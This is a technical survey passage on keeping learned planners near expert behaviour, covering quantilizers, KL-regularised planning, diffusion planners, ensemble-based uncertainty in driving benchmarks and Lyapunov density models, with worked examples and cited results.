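Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with a cleaner guarantee, called a *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. A quantilizer ranks actions or plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a *base distribution*, such as a model of how likely a person is to take each action. The fraction is measured by probability, so the top 1 per cent is the set of highest-ranked plans that the person would produce 1 per cent of the time in total.

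The guarantee follows in two lines. A quantilizer that uses the top 1/N multiplies the base density by N inside that set and reduces it to zero outside, so it never exceeds N times the base density. For any cost c(s) that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ N × E_base[c].

A 10 per cent quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 1 per cent quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer does not know what the cost is.

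MIRI also reports that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. If no plan may have more than N times its base density, the best strategy is to give the highest-ranked plans exactly N times theirs until the probabilities add up to one. Picking the best of N samples obeys the same limit but favours the highest-ranked plans less strongly. On average, the best of 100 samples ranks at about the top 1 per cent of the base distribution, while a 1 per cent quantilizer's choice ranks at the top 0.5 per cent.

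The bound is useful only if behaviour drawn from the base distribution rarely incurs the hidden cost. *When to Use Quantilization* argues that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures missing from the reward should therefore be rare in their own behaviour.

One objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that building a maximiser is often a very effective way to achieve that result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes handing decisions to a maximiser very unlikely. The bound also depends on the base distribution. Quantilizers perform badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

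Quantilization can also fail when it is applied separately to each decision in a sequence. Suppose a disaster requires three successive choices, and the expert makes each one independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The expert has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. But if each of these choices ranks highest, a planner that applies a 1 per cent quantilizer to each decision will make all three with certainty. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in tasks with finitely many states and actions, with a polynomial-time algorithm.

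### Limiting the average departure

Many systems limit an average instead, the KL divergence from the planner's distribution to the expert's. Let p be any distribution over plans, and choose p to maximise

E_p[R(s)] − β KL(p‖q).

To find the best p, define

p*(s) = q(s) exp(R(s)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln q(s) = ln p*(s) − R(s)/β + ln Z.

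Substitute this for ln q in the KL term. The rewards cancel, and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*. The best distribution is therefore p*, the expert's density multiplied by the exponentiated reward and then normalised.

If R is the log of the goal likelihood and β is 1, then p* is the Bayesian posterior q(s | φ) p(G | s, φ) / p(G | φ), the distribution of expert plans that meet the goal. Rhinehart and colleagues' planner searches for the most likely plan under this distribution, while a planner that optimises the KL objective exactly draws samples from it. In high dimensions the two can behave very differently, because the most likely plan need not be typical.

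Researchers call this approach *planning as inference* because it treats success as already observed and infers the actions that led to it. Conkey and Hermans list the cross-entropy method and path-integral control among the algorithms that follow from it. MBOP's averaging rule comes from path-integral control, and its weights have the form of p* with β = 1/κ. If MBOP drew its samples directly from the expert model, their weighted average would estimate the mean of p*.

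The same formula can guide training. Lee, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to generate whole plans and weighted each recorded trajectory by its exponentiated return. The average score on nine simulated walking and running datasets was 67 without weights, 72 with weights that rose linearly with return, and 78 with the exponential weights.

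As β shrinks, p* concentrates on the plans with the highest reward. A plan with zero probability under q also has zero probability under p*, but p* can greatly increase the probability of a plan that is very rare under q.

A 1 per cent quantilizer has a KL divergence of exactly ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, because its log-ratio is the same for every plan it might choose. One might expect any other policy with an allowance of 4.6 nats to be about as safe. But suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million, and let x be its probability under the new policy. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is

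x ln(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / 0.999999).

This reaches 4.6 nats when x is about 38 per cent. Such a policy behaves exactly like the expert 62 per cent of the time and causes the disaster the rest of the time. The log-ratio for the disaster is nearly 13 nats, but it has a weight of only 38 per cent in the average. Guaranteeing a disaster probability of at most one in 10,000 by limiting KL divergence alone would require a limit of about 0.00036 nats.

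| Method | What it limits | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on log-likelihood, unlimited reward | Nothing | 100% |
| Density threshold | The density of the chosen plan | 100% if the disaster passes the threshold |
| KL allowance of 4.6 nats | The average log-ratio | 38% |
| Best of 100 samples | The ratio for every plan, to at most 100 | 0.01% |
| 1% quantilizer | The ratio for every plan, to at most 100 | 0.01% |

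These are worst cases, in which the reward favours the disaster. If every other plan has the same reward, p* gives the disaster a 38 per cent chance when its reward is 13.3β higher, and a 99.8 per cent chance when it is 20β higher. If the disaster's reward is no higher than the other plans', p* makes it no more likely than the expert does. The choice of limit depends on how far the designer trusts the reward for plans that the expert hardly ever produces, because an average limit lets the planner pursue a rare but excellent plan, while a limit on every ratio protects against a rare plan whose reward is wrong.

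### Diffusion planners and their guidance

Diffusion planners are designed to sample directly from a distribution like p*. Janner, Du, Tenenbaum and Levine introduced the approach in 2022 with Diffuser. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) explains how diffusion planners work and why they sometimes plan a path through a wall.

Diffuser learns from whole recorded trajectories. During training, it takes a recorded trajectory τ⁰ and mixes in bell-shaped noise ε:

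τⁱ = √αᵢ τ⁰ + √(1 − αᵢ) ε.

As i increases, αᵢ falls towards zero, until almost nothing of the original is left. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy trajectory. To plan, Diffuser starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, resetting the plan's first state to the robot's current state at each denoising step. It then executes the first action and plans again. Because the network works on the whole plan at once, it avoids much of the error that builds up when a model predicts one time step after another.

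Without guidance, Diffuser produces plans like those in the data, good and bad alike. To favour high rewards, it uses a second network that estimates the final return J from a partly denoised plan. At every denoising step, Diffuser moves the plan in the direction that raises this estimate, by an amount that depends on a guidance scale ω. The aim is to sample from a distribution proportional to q(τ) exp(J(τ)), which is p* with β = 1.

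The second network learns a slightly wrong quantity. A noisy plan could still turn into many different finished plans, and training on squared error makes the network estimate their average return, E[J], whereas exact sampling requires ln E[exp(J)]. Suppose a noisy plan will become a plan worth 10 with probability w, and otherwise a plan worth 0. The network's estimate is 10w, and the correct quantity is ln(1 − w + w e¹⁰). As w increases, the correct quantity rises about ten times as fast as the estimate when w is 1 per cent, but only a fifth as fast when w is 50 per cent. The guidance is therefore too weak when a good outcome is unlikely and too strong when it is more likely.

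Inaccurate guidance can push a partly denoised plan away from anything the denoising network saw in training. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans the guidance error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions, which means that long plans for complicated robots could be affected most. The proof does not show how often a planner encounters such plans. Their maze tests are more direct evidence, because some of Diffuser's sampled paths went through walls, particularly in the larger maze.

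Their remedy, LoMAP, adds a correction after every guided step and requires no new training:

1. It estimates what the plan would look like without noise.
2. It finds the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. It adds noise to them, to match the current stage of denoising.
4. It finds the few directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation among these neighbours.
5. It removes any part of the plan that points in other directions.

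With LoMAP, fewer plans went through walls. The average score rose from 119.5 to 136.3 in mazes with a fixed goal, and from 77.5 to 82.8 on walking and running tasks. The largest gain came from combining LoMAP with a planner that first picks intermediate goals and then fills in the movements between them. That planner's average rose from 55.3 to 86.7 in mazes that a simulated four-legged "ant" walks through.

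The correction does not guarantee a feasible path. Like Boney and colleagues' penalty, it can allow a plan midway between two groups of recorded plans, because a flat surface fitted through both groups also contains the points between them.

### Ranking finished plans

A planner can also leave the denoising process unchanged, generate many plans and choose among them afterwards. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, cite several recent studies in which this worked better than guidance. The method resembles best-of-N sampling, with a learned value function scoring the plans. The value function may overrate a plan whose first steps are impossible. In a maze test with 500 candidates, ranking by value alone sometimes selected paths through walls.

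Their method, SAGE, adds a separate test of whether the robot can carry out the start of a plan. One network learns to represent states in a way that makes future states predictable. Another predicts the next state's representation from the current one and the action. The *energy* of a plan is the average difference, over its first ten steps, between these predictions and the states that the plan itself contains. SAGE discards the fifth of the plans with the highest energy, then picks the remaining plan with the highest value of

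J − 0.1 × energy.

SAGE uses both a cut-off and a penalty. The cut-off is relative, so SAGE always discards a fifth of the plans and keeps the rest, regardless of how many are possible.

Lu and colleagues checked the energy by shuffling the actions in short stretches of recorded trajectories. The energy rose sharply in those stretches. A shuffled step had higher energy than an ordinary step in 94 to 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the type of task.

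They also compared average scores with those of earlier planners:

| Tasks | Diffuser | Diffuser with LoMAP | Sampling and ranking | Sampling and ranking with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 77.5 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Mazes | 119.5 | 136.3 | 161.6 | 163.1 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 13.3 | 34.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 54.1 | not tested | 81.8 | 85.6 |

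Most of the improvement over Diffuser came from the sampling-and-ranking planner, although that planner differs from Diffuser in more than how it uses rewards. SAGE itself added an average of 2.1 points over 18 tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8). Its 1.5-point gain in the ordinary mazes was not statistically significant. SAGE increased planning time by about 7 per cent. Testing 20 or more steps instead of ten could lower scores, because the predictor's errors accumulated.

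Like MOPP's pruning, the energy tests whether a plan is possible according to the data, and not whether an expert would choose it.

### Planning around a forbidden region

Safety rules conflict with the data more strongly than rewards do. SafeDiffuser, an earlier planner, corrects the plan during denoising to keep it out of a forbidden region. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, show how such corrections can ruin a plan. They prove that the plan's expected squared distance from the data increases if the part of the correction pointing away from the data is sufficiently stronger than the denoising network's pull towards it, an effect they call *manifold rupture*.

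The condition is hard to check exactly, so they compared the total sizes of the two forces in a maze. In each of 100 episodes, the safety correction exceeded the network's pull at least once, and when active it was typically 79 times as strong. The comparison does not isolate the part that points away from the data, so it suggests that rupture is common but does not establish it.

Their own planner applies the safety rule before denoising begins. It groups recorded states into clusters and links two clusters if some recording went from one to the other in a fixed number of steps, 32 in the maze. It removes the clusters that lie in the forbidden region and finds the cheapest route through the rest, where a link from cluster i to cluster j costs

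λ_dist × distance + λ_prob × (−log P(j | i)).

P(j | i) is the share of recorded moves from i that led to j. A diffusion model then fills in each short stretch between fixed end points.

The second part of the cost is a log-likelihood penalty. Its sum along a route is the negative log-probability of that sequence of clusters under a simple model of the recordings, so it works like an imitation prior. The graph also sets a hard limit, because the planner cannot use a link that no recording contains.

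In the maze, this planner reached the goal without a collision in 98 per cent of 100 episodes, compared with 36 to 52 per cent for five other planners. SafeDiffuser succeeded in 36 per cent and took 41 seconds per plan, compared with one second for the graph-based planner. Some of the other planners could not take the forbidden region into account, which makes the comparison less even. The 98 per cent is also the result for the best of nine values that Yang and colleagues tried for one training setting. The other eight gave between 85 and 97 per cent, still far above the other planners.

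Removing the log-probability term from the route cost lowered success to 80 per cent. The routes became shorter, but some relied on moves that the recordings hardly supported. Removing the distance term instead left success at 98 per cent. In this maze, success depended much more on following well-recorded moves than on taking the shortest route.

The diffusion model was essential for walking and hopping. When the team replaced it with straight lines or smooth curves between the same end points, the plans stayed within the height limit, but the walker's score fell from 0.50 to at most 0.02 and the hopper's from 0.45 to at most 0.06. A legged robot usually cannot follow a smooth curve between two possible poses.

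Yang and colleagues expect this kind of graph to work less well for handling objects. Two similar robot poses can allow quite different next moves, depending on what the gripper is touching, and the clustering might group them together.

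## Scenes the expert model has never seen

Penalties, density thresholds and sampling can all rely on an imitative model's estimate of what an expert would do. The estimate can be badly wrong in a scene unlike any in the model's training data. For example, it may be wrong at a roundabout if all the training data came from a town with only ordinary junctions.

### Unlikely plans and unfamiliar scenes

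At an ordinary junction, the model gives a low density to a plan that cuts the corner, because the recordings contain many drivers at similar junctions and hardly any of them cut the corner. The recordings provide no such evidence about roundabouts. The model still assigns a density to every plan there, because q(s | φ) must integrate to one over plans s in every scene φ, even an unfamiliar one. Some plans will therefore score well, and nothing in the training ensures that they are good.

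The network might treat the roundabout as a straight road and predict a path over the central island. If it predicts that path with its usual confidence, the path scores about 104 nats, the same as an average plan in ordinary driving. The score can reveal an unlikely plan in a familiar scene, but the scene may be unfamiliar even when the score is high.

An obvious remedy is to add a density for the scene itself:

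log q(s, φ) = log q(s | φ) + log q(φ).

The last term might be very low at the roundabout, but it is the same for every plan the car could make from there. It therefore cannot change which plan the planner picks and can only serve as a warning.

### Density models can prefer foreign data

The density of a scene is unreliable even as a warning that the scene is unfamiliar. The idea of refusing to predict when an input has low density goes back to at least 1994. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested it on images by training a normalizing flow on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then giving it photographs of house numbers. The flow gave higher densities to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

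The flow needed an average of 3.46 bits for each of an image's 3,072 numbers on new photographs of animals and vehicles, the kind it was trained on, but only 2.39 bits on house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the log-likelihood of a whole image was about 2,300 nats higher on average for the house numbers. Two other types of density model also assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar data. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

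For example, suppose a model's density is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. A typical training image then has a log-density about 1,536 nats below the peak. Images with half the standard deviation around the same centre are only about 384 nats below it, so they score 1,152 nats higher, although the training data contain practically nothing like them. Nalisnick and colleagues found that differences in variance helped explain their result for flows that stretch all images by the same factor.

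Later flows had a similar problem. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* found in 2022 that one of them gave very high likelihoods to sketches and artistic renditions, which were rare in its training data. A car that monitored the probability density of its lidar maps might likewise assign a higher density to an empty car park than to any street it had driven on.

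### Exploiting the familiarity score

A planner can also find plans that a familiarity score overrates. Boney and colleagues, whose denoising penalty kept the reactor's plans close to its recordings, acknowledged that a planner can exploit weaknesses in the network meant to stop it from exploiting the dynamics model. They argued that a denoiser avoids this problem because it learns the gradient of the log-density rather than the density itself.

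For a planner that follows gradients, it makes sense to train a network on the gradients directly, because a density model can have small errors in its values and large errors in its gradients. But the network learns those gradients from data too. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network on points from two round clusters, centred at (−5, −5) and (5, 5) with a standard deviation of 1. The learned gradients were reliable only close to the centres.

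The reason is a lack of examples. In two dimensions, the share of a cluster's points more than r standard deviations from its centre is exp(−r²/2). At r = 5 this is about four in a million, so even a large dataset provides almost no information about the gradient there. A planner that has strayed that far needs a reliable gradient to bring it back.

The argument also fails for planners that do not use gradients, such as the cross-entropy method. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) concede in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* that the denoising penalty is inaccurate for these planners. The penalty ‖g(x) − x‖² measures how steep the log-density is, but these planners need a measure of how high it is. For a single bell curve, the squared steepness rises in proportion to the drop in log-density from the peak, so the penalty ranks plans correctly. With two peaks, it can rank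 them incorrectly, as at the fork described earlier.

Replacing the denoiser with a network that estimates the *energy*, the negative log-density up to a constant, raised the average return only slightly on the Half-Cheetah with the cross-entropy method, from 12,967 to 13,052. The energy estimate also comes from a learned network, so in principle a planner can exploit it too.

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, offer a better version of the argument. They start with a smoothed distance from a point x to the recorded points xᵢ:

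d_σ(x)² = −σ² ln Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + C,

where the sum runs over the recordings and C is a constant that keeps the result positive. Apart from constants, this equals −σ² times the log-density of the data after adding noise of standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, it approaches half the squared distance to the nearest recording.

They prove that a search that follows the gradient downhill while σ gradually falls to zero almost surely ends at a recorded point. With two recordings, at −1 and 1, the smoothed distance has a single minimum at zero, halfway between them, when σ is above 1. Once σ falls below 1, zero becomes a local maximum, and a search even slightly to one side slides towards the nearer recording. Gradually reducing the noise therefore avoids the problem that Boney's penalty has at a fork.

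The exact distance also bounds the dynamics model's error. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error at x is at most the error at the nearest recording plus L times the distance to that recording. For example, if the error at the recording is 0.1, L is 0.5 and the distance is 2, the error at x is at most 1.1. L is usually unknown, but one can estimate it from differences in error between recordings.

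Computing the exact distance means going through the whole dataset every time, so Suh and colleagues train a network to predict the distance's gradient at several noise levels. They acknowledge that this loses the exact guarantees. Song and Ermon also use several noise levels, because heavy noise provides training examples in regions the original data don't cover.

The learned gradients worked well. In one test, where each action was a 32 × 32 pixel image and a plan could contain 15,360 numbers, Suh's planner produced plans that closely matched what then happened in the simulator. When the team penalised disagreement within an ensemble instead, gradient search got stuck at unrealistic plans away from the data. Suh's planner also outscored an ensemble-based method on seven of nine simulated walking and running datasets, but that method trains a policy instead of planning, so the two differ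 in more than their measure of uncertainty. On one walker dataset, plain behaviour cloning scored 75.3 and Suh's planner scored 36.2.

Learning gradients at several noise levels helps a search return to the data, but a planner may still find errors in those gradients. This approach also does not solve the roundabout problem, because the car is already in an unfamiliar scene and every available plan starts there.

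### Combining several expert models

Filos and colleagues tackle unfamiliar scenes by training several imitative models instead of one. Each starts from different random parameters and learns from a different random resample of the same demonstrations. The models should agree in familiar scenes, where they all had similar examples, and may disagree elsewhere because nothing in the data forces them to extrapolate in the same way. The disagreement about a plan s is the variance of its log-likelihood across the models:

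u(s) = Var_k [log q_k(s | φ)].

Filos and colleagues call their method *robust imitative planning*. It combines the models' scores for each plan before adding the goal likelihood. The worst-case rule maximises

min_k log q_k(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ),

and the averaging rule replaces the minimum with the mean of the log-likelihoods.

Suppose three models score three plans at the roundabout, and that all three plans meet the goal equally well.

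| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the island | 118 | 86 | 75 | 75 | 93 | 333 |
| Turn against the traffic | 66 | 107 | 70 | 66 | 81 | 341 |
| Follow the roundabout | 90 | 88 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 3 |

Model 1 alone would send the car over the island, and model 2 alone would send it into oncoming traffic. The worst-case rule picks the safe plan because it is the only one that no model scores very low. The averaging rule picks the plan that crosses the island because model 1's high score outweighs the low scores from the other two. If model 1 had given that plan 108 nats instead of 118, the plan's average would have fallen to 89.7 and the averaging rule would also have picked the safe plan.

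If one badly trained model scores every plan far lower than the other models do, the worst-case rule always uses that model's scores, and the planner follows it alone. The averaging rule avoids this problem because lowering all of one model's scores by the same amount lowers every plan's average equally. Filos and colleagues suggest a softer alternative that uses the lower end of the scores instead of only the minimum.

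An ensemble also makes exploitation harder but doesn't rule it out. If each of three models independently overrates one bad plan in ten, a single model will overrate about 100 of 1,000 bad plans, but all three will overrate only about one. A search over a million bad plans would still find about a thousand that all three overrate. The models' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since all of them learn from the same expert and usually have the same architecture. If all three treat the roundabout as a straight road, they will all rate driving over the island highly, and the variance between their ratings will be low.

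### Tests on turns, hills and roundabouts

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA driving simulator to see how often the models' disagreement helps. They trained every planner on the autopilot's driving in Town01, then tested it on roads and traffic unlike those in its training, including hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles. They ran ten drives per scene from randomised starting conditions, and counted a drive as a success only if the car reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation.

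| Planner | Unusual turns, 70 drives | Busy town, 110 drives | Hills, 40 drives | Roundabouts, 50 drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy with commands | 66% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| One imitative model | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 65% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 63% | 87.5% | 42% |

The cloned policy is the method of Codevilla and colleagues, and the single imitative model is that of Rhinehart and colleagues. On roundabouts, the worst-case ensemble succeeded in 42 per cent of drives and the single model in 20 per cent. The single model's figure comes from the paper's table, but the text describes its success as "almost 0%". The difference between the two models is about two and a half standard errors if the drives are independent, which they may not be, because there were only five roundabout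 scenes.

The best-score rule gives each plan the highest score that any model assigns to it. Under this rule, the ensemble managed only 6 per cent on roundabouts, worse than a single model. The improvement therefore depended on giving weight to the models that scored a plan poorly, not just on having more models. It is unclear from these results whether the worst or the average score is the better choice. The worst-case rule had two more successful drives on unusual turns and two more on roundabouts, while the averaging rule had four more on hills and two more in the busy town.

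Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. The ensemble can choose a good plan only if the search finds one that all of its models rate reasonably well, and at least some of the models rate the bad plans poorly.

### Warnings and requests for help

When no plan is good, the car should at least detect the problem. For each planner, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and checked the planner's uncertainty four seconds beforehand. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning of the crashes, but the single model's log-likelihood was not.

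This failure is consistent with the earlier test, in which Rhinehart and colleagues' score flagged 97.5 per cent of plans to points off the road. Those waypoints forced the planner to make an unlikely plan in scenes with roads familiar to the model. In an unfamiliar scene, the planner can choose whichever plan the model overrates most, so the chosen plan can have a high score even when the car is about to crash.

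In the adaptive variant, AdaRIP, the car asks an expert for a demonstration if the chosen plan's variance exceeds a threshold. It follows the expert's plan instead of its own, adds the demonstration to its data and updates the models. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on a validation dataset to keep missed warnings at a chosen rate. An idealised Bayesian imitator, discussed below, also defers to its expert when its models are uncertain.

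In the tests, CARLA's autopilot supplied the demonstrations immediately, whereas a human driver would need enough warning to take over. On the tasks where the ordinary ensemble had done worst, success rose with the number of demonstrations. But AdaRIP needs many demonstrations, and learning about new scenes can make it forget old ones, which the team left for future work. AdaRIP also won't request a demonstration if the models agree on a bad plan.

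### How far to trust an ensemble

Recent comparisons outside driving suggest that ensembles are a good default. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, calls them the de facto gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty, but adds that their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are properly calibrated. In the *probly* benchmark (2026), ensembles clearly beat a single network at recognising images very different from the training data. Evidential models, which are single networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty, were among the worst.

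But disagreement measures unfamiliarity only indirectly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. If its members have learned nearly the same function, they will agree even when they are all wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks that process data as linked nodes. The networks converged to very similar predictions despite different random starts, and they continued to agree when the data changed and their errors grew.

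*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the dataset grows. Suppose several models each fit a straight line to a car's braking distance at different speeds, using recordings at 20 to 50 kilometres an hour. With more recordings in that range, the lines move closer together everywhere, including at 120 kilometres an hour. The models' predictions for that speed are then nearly the same, even though none of the models has data for it, and they are all much too short because the true relationship is curved.

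### Novelty detection in world models

World models make it possible to check the familiarity of each scene that a plan would lead to, as well as that of the present one. These predicted scenes differ between plans, so their novelty can affect which plan the planner chooses. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, tried this with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on the same images as the world model, on the assumption that it would reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly. The planner then minimises

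L = L_g + w Σ L_r,

where L_g is the distance from the final predicted state to the goal, L_r is the reconstruction error of each predicted state, and w is a weight.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to arrange small particles, a rope and a cloth. The training sets were deliberately small, with only 100 trajectories of five frames each for the cloth. The table shows the final distance from the goal, so lower is better.

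| Task | No detector (w = 0) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The method reduced the distance by 7 per cent for particles, 27 per cent for rope and 42 per cent for cloth. But each figure is an average over only five scenes and comes from the weight that worked best for that task. The cloth results also jump up and down as the weight increases, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, for rope and cloth, every weight tested did better than using no detector, so the method probably helps there.

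A detector that checks only predicted states can miss implausible transitions between them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never covered one dangerous region. When an imagined plan took the car into that region, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked familiar, but the jump was absurd. Jing and Boularias's detector could miss this kind of error because it never checks whether the action could have led to the predicted state.

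Seo and colleagues compared three measures of unfamiliarity in a simple driving task. They recorded 1,000 trajectories that never entered a forbidden zone, then trained a safety filter to override actions that would lead to unfamiliar transitions. The filter identified only 56 per cent of unsafe states when it used the density of the predicted state alone, 87 per cent when it used the density of the state and action together, and 95 per cent when it used disagreement within an ensemble. Averaged over safe and unsafe states, the accuracies were 77, 92 and 94 per cent, so including the action improved accuracy much more than replacing the density model with an ensemble.

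The threshold also mattered. Raising the ensemble's threshold by 0.3 cut its accuracy from 94 to 71 per cent. The team set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out recordings so that familiar trajectories rarely cause an alarm. This method does not guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar ones.

In a harder task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran the task from 1,000 starting positions.

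| Safety filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Ensemble disagreement did best, but a fifth of the attempts still failed. Seo and colleagues caution that predictions for familiar transitions can still be wrong, and that their ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the model's real uncertainty.

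Detectors that need less computation than ensembles can also do well. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of spotting when a robot trained by imitation was about to fail. It left out ensembles because they need more computation and because earlier work had found *random network distillation* to be better. This method trains one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly chosen network on the training data, then treats a poor match on a new input as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Random network distillation was among the top three methods in 10 of 16 comparisons in simulation.

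Xu and colleagues' own score did slightly better, reaching the top three in 11 of the 16. It uses a flow to convert an observation into noise and measures how far the noise is from zero. Unlike an ordinary log-likelihood, it leaves out the term for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space, which is hard to estimate accurately. Omitting it may also help with foreign data, because this term accounted for most of the house numbers' advantage in Nalisnick's main experiment. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since Nalisnick's flows that stretched all images equally also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood.

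The best method for each task averaged about 76 per cent accuracy in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the errors arose because robots can succeed in unfamiliar scenes. One robot had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, and it sometimes succeeded with a green one. When Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only familiar scenes, most methods raised too many alarms in new ones, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt. Recalibrating on successful attempts from the new setting helped, but engineers cannot collect those in advance for a scene they have not anticipated.

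## Staying familiar in later steps, and the part played by chance

A planner can also reach an unfamiliar scene through a familiar step. Suppose many recorded drivers at a junction turn into a depot and switch off the recorder soon afterwards. Turning in has a density of 0.5 under the recordings, but every action inside the depot has a density of 0.01. Staying on the ring road has a density of 0.2 now and at every later step. A threshold of 0.1 on the next step admits both actions. Applying the same threshold to the lowest density the car would have to accept at any step, now or later, admits only staying on the ring road.

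### The lowest density still to come

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, adapted such a rule from control theory. Control engineers often prove that a machine is stable with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns every state an energy that the controller can always keep from rising. Kang's team put unfamiliarity in place of energy. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let f(s, a) be the next state. A *Lyapunov density model* is a continuous function G that meets two conditions for every s and a:

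1. There is a next action a′ for which G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. G(s, a) ≥ −ln P(s, a).

The first condition means the agent can always find an action that keeps G from rising. The second means that a low G implies a high density. So if G is at most −ln c at the first step, the agent can keep choosing actions with a density of at least c forever. The planner still has to check G at every step, because the guarantee is only that such actions exist.

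Many functions meet both conditions, and some of them forbid far more than necessary. The least restrictive is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of −ln P(s_t, a_t)].

This is the negative logarithm of the highest achievable minimum density. It is 4.61 for the depot and 1.61 for the ring road. A density threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a limit of 2.30.

To calculate G, one starts with −ln P everywhere and repeats the update

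G(s, a) ← max{−ln P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)}.

The depot starts at 0.69, below the ring road's 1.61, but rises to 4.61 after one update. Each update takes one more future step into account. The procedure resembles learning a value function, except that it passes back the worst density instead of adding up rewards.

Kang and colleagues prove that a simpler remedy, applying the density threshold to every step of the plan, can fail for any finite horizon, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data. In a five-step version of their example, a counter starts at 0 on a number line and earns reward for moving right. Half of the recordings run left to −5 and end with the counter standing still. The other half run right to 5 and end with one action picked at random from, say, a hundred. Each recorded pair of state and action has a probability of 1/12, except those last random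 actions, which have 1/1,200 each.

Five steps to the right all pass a threshold of 1/12, so the planner takes the first of them. From then on the recordings contain only moves to the right, and at 5 every action falls far below the threshold. With a limit on G, the planner can't take that first step and moves the counter left, where it can stand still indefinitely at a density of 1/12.

In both examples, the recordings either end or diverge. If the dynamics are deterministic and the recordings are complete, a common action always leads to a common state. The density can then fall only because experts take many different actions in that state, which does not necessarily mean that the state is unfamiliar.

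### Learning G from recordings

In practice P and f are unknown. Kang's team fit a normalizing flow to the recorded states and actions to estimate the density, and use recorded transitions in place of f. They train one network to represent G and another to find the action with the lowest G. The second network would tend to find actions whose G the first network underestimates, so they add a training term that raises G for actions outside the data.

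The learned G can still be badly wrong. The bound on its average error includes the term

Rε / (1 − γ),

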